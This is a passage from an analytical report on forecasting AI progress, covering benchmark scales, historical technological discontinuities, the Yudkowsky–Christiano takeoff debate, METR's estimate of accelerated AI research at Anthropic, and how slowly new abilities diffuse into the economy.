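Steady progress can also produce a rush of solved problems. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores, each additional unit of ability multiplies a very small chance of success by about 2.7. If a model solves 4 of 4,000 equally hard problems (0.1%), raising its ability one unit at a time brings the total to 11, 29, 79 and then 207. Someone who follows only the news would hear almost nothing for a long time and then hear about breakthroughs every week, even though ability rose steadily.

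Trying thousands of problems also makes the best result more impressive, because the famous successes are the best results from a very large set. None of this rules out a real break. gw guesses that one of OpenAI's mathematical results came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an unreleased model with the same pretraining, which would place it after the February break in loss. But connecting the result to that break would require earlier models' scores on the same problems.

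### How the choice of scale can create or hide a break

A claim that progress has sped up assumes that every unit on the chart represents the same amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses temperature as an example of a scale with equal units, since one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI ability has equal units. One more point on a benchmark might reflect a tiny or an enormous improvement, depending on which questions are left.

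Suppose that true ability is $C$ and researchers plot some increasing function of it, $y = g(C)$. The slope on their chart is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

Steady progress looks like acceleration if $g'$ rises with ability and like a slowdown if $g'$ falls. A time horizon that doubles every few months is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale it curves upward ever more steeply. Ge and colleagues and METR disagree partly because they fit curves on different scales.

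The choice of scale matters less for sudden breaks. If the rate of progress doubles overnight, ability is the same just before and just after, so $g'(C)$ is also the same and the slope on the chart doubles. A real jump remains a jump on any continuous scale that rises with ability. Changing the scale therefore can't remove a sharp break, although it can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. But with only a few models a year, a sharp break and a gradual bend often look alike.

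Equal steps on a scale can also differ in how hard they are for AI to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

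If models were improving steadily, their horizons would seem to grow quickly through that range and then slow down. Instead, going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40, mostly through the easy range, took 21 months, while the much harder climb from 40 minutes to 12 hours took 14. If Fithian is right, the usual chart understates the acceleration after o1.

The ECI has a different problem, which is that people keep making new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind. dprkay suggests this might tend to produce straight lines. It could also produce the same false break in several measures at once. If developers began training heavily on the kinds of programming and mathematics tasks that both the ECI and the time horizon use, both measures would have accelerated in 2024 even if broader ability hadn't. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence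 than it appears, and WeirdML's straight line is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

But no choice of scale can reconcile pretraining loss with the ECI. If both measured the same ability on different scales, two models with equal loss would have equal ECI scores. GPT-4o and o3 have equal loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points.

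## How does the choice of representation change forecasts of discontinuities?

Two forecasters can agree that an AI milestone is six years away on average but disagree about whether it could arrive within two, only because they represent the progress leading to it differently.

### One milestone drawn five ways

Suppose that developers need three breakthroughs, one after another, and that each takes a random time averaging two years. Suppose also that a team is just as likely to succeed next month however long it has already been trying. The chance that developers finish all three within $t$ years is then

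$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-t/2}\left(1 + \frac{t}{2} + \frac{(t/2)^2}{2}\right)$$

The average wait is six years, but it can vary a lot by chance. The probability that it is under two years is $1 - 2.5/e$, or about 8%, and the probability that it exceeds ten and a half years is about 10%.

A second, independent route of the same kind raises the chance of finishing within two years to about 15%, because only one of the routes has to work. If developers can pursue the three breakthroughs in parallel rather than one after another, they wait only for the slowest, and the average time to finish falls to $2(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3})$, or about 3.7 years.

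A trend line gives a very different forecast. Suppose an index of ability will reach the required level in six years at its present slope, but the slope could be 20% higher or lower. The milestone then arrives in five to seven and a half years. The slope would have to triple for it to arrive in two.

| How the forecaster draws the route | Years to the milestone | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
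| Three breakthroughs in sequence | 6 on average | 8% |
| Two independent routes like that | 4.1 on average | 15% |
| Three breakthroughs in parallel | 3.7 on average | 25% |
| Thirty small steps in sequence | 6 on average | under one in a million |
| Linear trend, slope uncertain by 20% | 5 to 7.5 | almost none |

The fourth row is still a tech tree, with thirty steps that take about ten weeks each. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over that many steps, so there is an 80% chance that the wait will be between 4.6 and 7.4 years, almost the same range as for the trend line. The early chance in the first row therefore comes from having only a few large, unpredictable steps, and a tree with enough small ones is practically a trend. (This assumes that the delays are independent. If the whole field might turn out to be slow or fast, the range widens again.)

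New evidence also affects the two kinds of forecast differently. If two years pass without a breakthrough, the forecaster with three steps still expects to wait six more years, but two flat years would be strong evidence against a trend forecast. If the first breakthrough comes next month, the average remaining wait drops to four years, and the chance of finishing within two more years rises from 8% to 26%. On a chart where each breakthrough closes a third of the gap, this first breakthrough would be a discontinuity of two years.

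### How often have technologies jumped?

Looking at how often other technologies have jumped is one way to choose between these pictures. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, collected cases over several years, covering 38 trends. For each new record in a trend, the group extended the earlier data as a straight line or an exponential, then calculated how many years ahead of that projection the record was. It called a discontinuity large if it equalled more than a century of progress at the old rate, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

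*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities and another 53 that produced smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, and a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin. About a third of the trends in the paper had at least one jump this large.

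Several of the jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold on one measure before its progress on another counted. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, was about as fast as an ocean liner. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the crossing-speed record jumped even though planes had been improving gradually for years. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump, because a missile that coasts most of the way has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace points out that someone following rockets separately could have predicted that jump.

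Other jumps had different causes. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT because they used a newly discovered physical process. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, believed in building a giant ship, but it never filled its cargo holds. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried little explosive. Such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building.

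These cases suggest that a jump is more likely in something people haven't been trying hard to improve. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead by about seven thousand years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but they did not clearly improve destruction per dollar.

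The study can't give a true base rate, because the researchers mostly chose trends that they or others suspected had jumps. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. Four of the ten large events come from three overlapping trends about crossing the Atlantic. The results also depend on which curve the researchers extended. Warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead instead of about 400.

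The rate of discontinuities also depends on whether we count by year or by data point. A trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or about 0.6% over six years. But each new data point had a 1.4% chance, so an AI index that got ten new records a year would have a 57% chance of at least one over six years. Neither rate transfers well to AI, because AI progress is so fast. A time horizon that doubles every seven months would double 171 times in a century. A better guide may be the share of total progress that came from large, robust discontinuities, which was about 14% in an average trend.

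Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither jumped by ten years. Chess program ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win in an image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Grace also noticed that discontinuities often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in fourteen of them at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She made this observation quickly and thought someone should check it, but it fits reasoning models, which Epoch AI found brought both a jump and a faster trend. A forecaster who marks such an event as a completed step and then goes back to the old slope would miss the change in the rate of progress, which matters more than the jump.

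### Does a worse version always come first?

Grace (2015) listed several reasons why AI progress might jump more than progress in ships or bridges: a single insight can greatly improve software, nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, the ideas behind intelligence might be simple, and AI might improve itself. The best-known argument about this is between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents it as the sequel to a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson argued that the AI revolution would take decades, with each technology serving as a starting point for the next.

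In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that has already changed the world a lot. He made this precise by predicting that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky commented on the essay in 2021, and the two then argued about it directly.

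Yudkowsky expects that several pieces have to come together before an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and that having most of them gives a developer little of the final result. In tech-tree terms, he is describing a strict node. His favorite example is human evolution. Our brains are bigger than those of chimpanzees but built on much the same plan, yet chimpanzees have done essentially none of the engineering we have.

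Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, so it didn't turn chimpanzees into mediocre engineers. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should develop and sell a mediocre version of an ability before a strong one. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers are already working hard on the ability that matters. The AI Impacts data mildly support Christiano, since jumps were rarer in trends closer to the main purpose of an activity. Nuclear weapons are a problem for his argument because armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries, but couldn't make progress gradual because nobody had known that the energy was there.

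AI's recent history mostly fits Christiano's prediction about abilities. Chain-of-thought prompting was a weaker version of the reasoning models that followed more than two years later. Even the mathematical results of 2026 had forerunners, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two of them.

In August, three months before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a staff member at Anthropic with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis, which holds that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66% of them do, up from a previous best of about 42%. In September, an OpenAI model proved that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force drives the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with AI systems,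 had obtained similar results for two related sets of equations in mid-August, building on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that used a rougher kind of force.

Weaker results did come first, but the first of these was a very large jump. Brian Conrey had proved in 1989 that a little over 40% of the zeros lie on the line, and mathematicians gained only about one percentage point in the next 31 years. At that rate, another 24 points would have taken more than 700 years. Christiano could fairly reply that he predicted smooth progress in what AI systems can do, not in a number that only a few specialists were working on. Still, the weaker version gave only three months' warning.

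Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Someone who had considered the two forecasters equally reliable should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. However, the question tests their expectations about the speed of progress more than its smoothness, since fast but steady progress would also have reached that standard.

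Whether progress appears to jump can also depend on which models one can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue for a single step at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models in METR's November assessment rule this out and show a steeper slope. If a company improves its systems every week but releases one only every few months, outsiders will see gradual progress as a series of jumps.

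Christiano has the better record so far on AI abilities. His prediction about the economy is untested, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Yudkowsky's main claim is also untested, because it concerns systems that can redesign themselves and overpower everyone else. Gradual progress before such systems exist wouldn't refute it.

### Dated milestones against extended trends

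We can also judge forecasters by their results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the main forecasting methods, describes a large survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Their median for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

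The 69-year gap between the two dates is strange. Some of it makes sense, because replacing all workers takes more than having machines that could do their jobs. But rewording a question about the same achievement can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. None of these forecasts can be checked yet, and Sarma and colleagues say that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to show whose probabilities are reliable.

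Errors in trend forecasts at least show up quickly. By February 2026, METR's original trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, had fallen about 15 months behind actual progress. The error was large, but it didn't take decades to discover, and the trend had the direction right.

Forecasts of a jump have also failed. ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. METR initially estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and later raised the estimate to about three hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress had sped up by around half, without any very large jumps.

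Greenblatt, whose earlier forecast was too fast because it expected a jump, then made one that was too slow because it expected only a mild acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.7 times.

Forecasters who use a trend to date a milestone can misjudge the slope of the trend or the level that corresponds to the milestone. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo changed both estimates for the Automated Coder in April 2026. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he reduced the length of the tasks an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one. The reduction in task length alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the milestone forward by six months at the new pace. By August,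 Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to this milestone.

A forecaster can sometimes predict a bend in a trend by splitting the trend into its parts. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total was bound to speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth sped up. For example, if OpenAI grows 3.5 times a year and Anthropic 10 times, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times a year when Anthropic has a tenth of it and 6.8 times when Anthropic has half. The overall trend changed in the same way when missiles overtook planes.

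Overall, extrapolating trends has been the better way to forecast the next year or so, as long as the forecaster keeps updating the slope. It works badly when the slope itself changes, and AI is now the most likely cause of such a change.

### AI research as a node and as a feedback

In many scenarios, "AI that can do AI research" is a single node. Little happens until a developer completes it, and then progress accelerates sharply. The alternative is to treat AI's help with research as a feedback loop, in which better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner.

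The difference is large even if both forecasters start from the same trend. Suppose the milestone that is six years away at the present pace would let AI do research by itself. If the milestone is represented as a node, the pace stays the same for six years and then leaps. With feedback, suppose the pace rises smoothly, doubling each time developers cover half of the original distance. They reach the halfway point after about 2.2 years and the milestone after about 3.2, by which time research is four times as fast as at the start. The milestone arrives almost three years sooner, without any jump on the chart.

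Until recently, this question was mostly theoretical. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, partly because its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. That possibility is easy to overlook when thinking of full automation as a single node. Six months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that such an acceleration was under way.

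Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR reached its estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

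The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. So the pace of progress had probably doubled before this node of the tree was complete.

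Some of the argument since then has been about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which is for AI making progress twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly said its speedup in August was "not yet" a factor of two, while METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. Anyone who represents progress as discrete nodes will find the gap important, but it makes almost no difference to a forecast based on the rate of progress.

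### How much faster are the researchers?

If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She measures progress in effective compute, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as how much more compute an older model's developers would have needed, using the methods they had, to match a newer model. Effective compute grows through more computing power and better methods, and speeding up researchers accelerates only the improvement in methods.

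Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from more computing power. If this part continues at its old pace while total progress doubles, methods have to improve $m$ times as fast, where

$$s + (1-s)\,m = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

A share of one third gives 2.5 and a share of one half gives 3, the two ends of Cotra's range. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

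Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, doubling the pace then takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, and staff informally put it at about twelve.

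That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on how important experiments are assumed to be. If labor counted for a third instead of a half, the range of four to nine would become eight to twenty-seven. In July, Kwa (2026) made a separate estimate based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before. He calculated that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his modeling.

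### Will the acceleration continue?

The same doubling of pace can support different forecasts. Suppose a developer is halfway to the milestone in the earlier example, so three years of work remain at the original pace. If the speedup ends now, the milestone is three years away. If the doubled pace continues, it is a year and a half away. If the pace keeps doubling as before, it is 13 months away. Cotra's subtitle gives the last kind of forecast for superintelligence, which naive extrapolation puts less than a year away if the acceleration compounds.

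Davidson considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely. Progress might then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computing power. The assessment has made him only moderately more confident that this will happen, because the acceleration depends on a feedback loop in which more capable AI provides more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

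We can give each stage a number. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability (measured in effective compute) produces $a$ doublings of research labor, that each doubling of labor produces $b$ doublings of research effort, and that each doubling of all the effort so far, $I$, produces $c$ doublings of capability. With computing power fixed, the current effort is then proportional to $I^{abc}$, so

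$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto I^{\,abc}$$

If $abc$ is exactly 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If it is greater than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is the explosion. If it is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. With invented values of $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 1.5$, the product is 0.75 and progress slows. Raising $a$ to 1.5 increases the product to 1.125, and progress explodes.

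Davidson thinks the evidence raises his estimate of $a$ the most, because labor seems to have grown much more than he would have expected from two years of progress on the index. It raises his estimate of $c$ a little, since some of the speedup in late 2025 probably happened because progress had become easier. It barely changes his view of $b$. Research sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labor is useless without such growth. But he finds it more plausible that computing power limits the speedup to several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Some new methods might also work only at larger scales, in which case even very capable researchers would have to wait for more chips.

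Lifland and colleagues are more confident than Davidson that an explosion is coming. They calculate that AI's contribution at Anthropic is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. But being ahead early doesn't show that the scenario's later stages will follow, because the early stages depend mostly on coding and the later ones on judgment.

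AI is still weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests that METR released in late November. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to judgment because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

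On a tech tree, research judgment would be a missing prerequisite, and the explosion couldn't start until AI had it, whereas in the feedback picture it limits how much AI can speed up research. If human judgment takes up a fifth of a research project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research can go at most five times as fast. If AI also took over half of the judgment work, the limit would rise to ten.

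## How long does a new ability take to reach users and change the economy?

Unlike the cities in *Civilization*, people take up a new technology at different times, use it to different degrees, and often have to reorganize their work before they gain much from it.

### The S-curve of adoption

In 1969, the marketing researcher Frank Bass proposed a simple model of how a new product spreads. Some people adopt it independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and others imitate people who already have it. Let $F$ be the share of all eventual users who have adopted the product so far. Then

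$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

The term $1-F$ is the share who haven't adopted yet, and $p$ is the yearly rate at which they adopt independently. The parameter $q$ measures imitation. It adds nothing at first, when there is nobody to copy, and adds almost $q$ to the rate once nearly everyone has the product. Starting from no users, the solution is

$$F(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-(p+q)t}}{1 + \frac{q}{p}\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

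Suppose that $p$ is 0.02 and $q$ is 0.4. After one year, 2% of the eventual users have adopted the product. The share rises to 25% after five years, 76% after ten and 96% after fifteen, following an S-shaped curve. Without imitation ($q = 0$), the share after ten years would be only 18%. The product reaches half of its eventual users in 7.4 years. Doubling $p$ shortens this to 5.6 years, and doubling $q$ instead shortens it to 4.6.

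A free app that runs on any phone presumably has a much higher $p$ than a machine tool. But the model treats adoption as all-or-nothing, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who uses it all day. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow the logistic curve, a close relative of Bass's, when diffusion is measured by how intensively people use them.

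### Lags between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. It used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that newer technologies had spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. Both averages measure the time until a technology first arrives in a country, so widespread use comes later.

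| Technology | Invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The trend toward shorter lags is probably real, but the table exaggerates it. The figure for 4G is based on how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it. A technology from 2009 also can't show a 40-year lag in data that end in 2023. The lag for electric vehicles is long partly because the researchers count from a General Motors prototype rather than from a later date.

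Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich countries do. The average adoption lag is a poor guide to any one technology. Considered separately, differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 28%. A forecaster therefore needs to know what slows the adoption of AI in particular.

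### Why factories gained so late from electricity

The best-studied case of a long lag is the electrification of American factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* retells the economic historian Paul David's account. By David's figures, only 3% of homes had electric lighting around 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

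David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why factory owners were in no hurry to rebuild their plants for electric power. Their existing plants used heavy shafts and belts to carry water or steam power to the machines. Most of these plants still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Many owners instead added electric motors that turned sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive.

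The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts or walls strong enough to support them, so builders could put everything on one floor and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. Workers could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

Electricity supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then more than 5% a year during the 1920s. Factories were therefore about half electrified before most of the benefit appeared, so even a perfect forecast of adoption would have given the wrong date for the effect.

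Electric motors were only one cause. Regional utilities had made power much cheaper, and inflation-adjusted hourly wages were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. David and Wright think new technology and a changed labor market together produced the surge. A tech tree could include unit drive and the one-story factory as further steps, but a rise in wages doesn't fit naturally into one.

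### The case that AI will be slow too

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will similarly transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to cover major technologies too, including electricity and the internet.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of methods, such as language models, from the development of products that use them, each person's or firm's decision to adopt a product, and the wider changes in organizations, habits and laws that let people benefit from it. They picture methods as a ladder, where each rung builds on those below and makes it easier to get a computer to do something new. So they accept something like a single-branch tech tree for methods, but not for the effects of those methods. They allow that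 methods could improve suddenly, but argue that such an improvement would still have to pass through the slower stages that follow.

Safety is one reason these stages are slow. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

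The need to learn from real use also often slows developers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades, because companies couldn't safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved safe. Offices have a milder version of this problem. Much of what employees know about how their organization works isn't written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

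### The case that AI will be faster

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* sets out the main reasons AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. Firms had to reorganize their work around those technologies, for example by redesigning factories for electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to the job. A coding agent can already connect itself to a company's old software. AI may also be so useful that startups, or countries with few regulations, adopt it quickly and outcompete everyone else. And it runs on devices people already own, so they don't have to wait for new wiring as they did with electricity.

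In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to a new ability from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They think instant access has probably made adoption only slightly faster, though it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use new features.

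The example of reasoning models supports their argument less than it seems to. They mention that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The main obstacle was apparently that users had to select the model from a menu, and OpenAI removed that step with an update. A developer can therefore shorten some lags a great deal by making a new ability the default, but it can't change a hospital's procedures or a country's laws in the same way.

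*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a different objection, that AI's effects may well arrive gradually "at first" even if AI is unlike past technologies. Early adoption data can't settle whether AI resembles them, because slow and fast adoption curves both start near zero.

### Many users, but how much use?

The number of people who use AI supports the faster view. In September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. According to PPC Land, Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. A survey in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years, though they cost far more than a free chatbot.

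The same survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how much people use AI. AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours, enough to raise labor productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. The survey was done before most people had access to capable AI agents, so the share is probably higher now, but we can't work out how much higher from user numbers alone.

The speed of adoption also depends on the job. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Programmers adopted AI much faster. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, AI was helping to write about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. The least experienced programmers used it most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

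### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good case for studying how AI abilities turn into effects, because AI is very good at it and programmers leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared their output.

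For developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, output at each stage rose by the following factors:

| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with effort at the current stage, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. If the earlier output grows by a factor $A$ and the effort stays the same, the output of the current stage grows by

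$$G = \big[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight of the earlier output, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At $\sigma = 0$, extra code is useless without extra review, while at 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of review. Demirer and colleagues estimated $\theta$ at about 0.75 and $\sigma$ at about 0.25, which makes $\rho$ −3.

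With these values, doubling the earlier output raises the current stage's output by 43%, and multiplying it by ten raises it by 59%. An unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. The same loss occurs at every stage, and five stages separate a line of code from a release. Even unlimited free code would therefore raise releases by only about 9% if nothing else changed. Autocomplete more than tripled the amount of code developers wrote and raised releases by 10%, so on this model it has already delivered about all that faster typing can. (The match isn't independent evidence, because the researchers estimated the model's values from the autocomplete data.)

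Agents had a larger effect because they also help with later stages. They can prepare a whole pull request, and they raised the number of pull requests by much more than the model predicts from faster writing alone. The bottleneck is moving toward the end of the process, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later work. This is some evidence for Newman's point that AI can do part of the integration itself.

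AI can also make a bottleneck worse. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects are receiving more low-quality, AI-written submissions, which take up their core developers' time. That leaves less time to review better code.

The study may understate the benefits. A release might contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. And the model holds human effort at each stage fixed, though a developer who saves time writing code could spend it on review.

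But the researchers found a similar pattern in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of each month's new apps didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or people had no time to find and try them, which better coding won't solve.

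### When can a tree leave out the lag?

A tree that attaches effects directly to abilities dates the effects too early. In the Bass example, the tree would show the full effect as soon as the ability arrived, but five years later only a quarter of the eventual users would have it. In the factory example, the effect came even later than adoption. The tree also leaves out other things the effect depends on, such as reviewers, new factory layouts or a regulator's approval.

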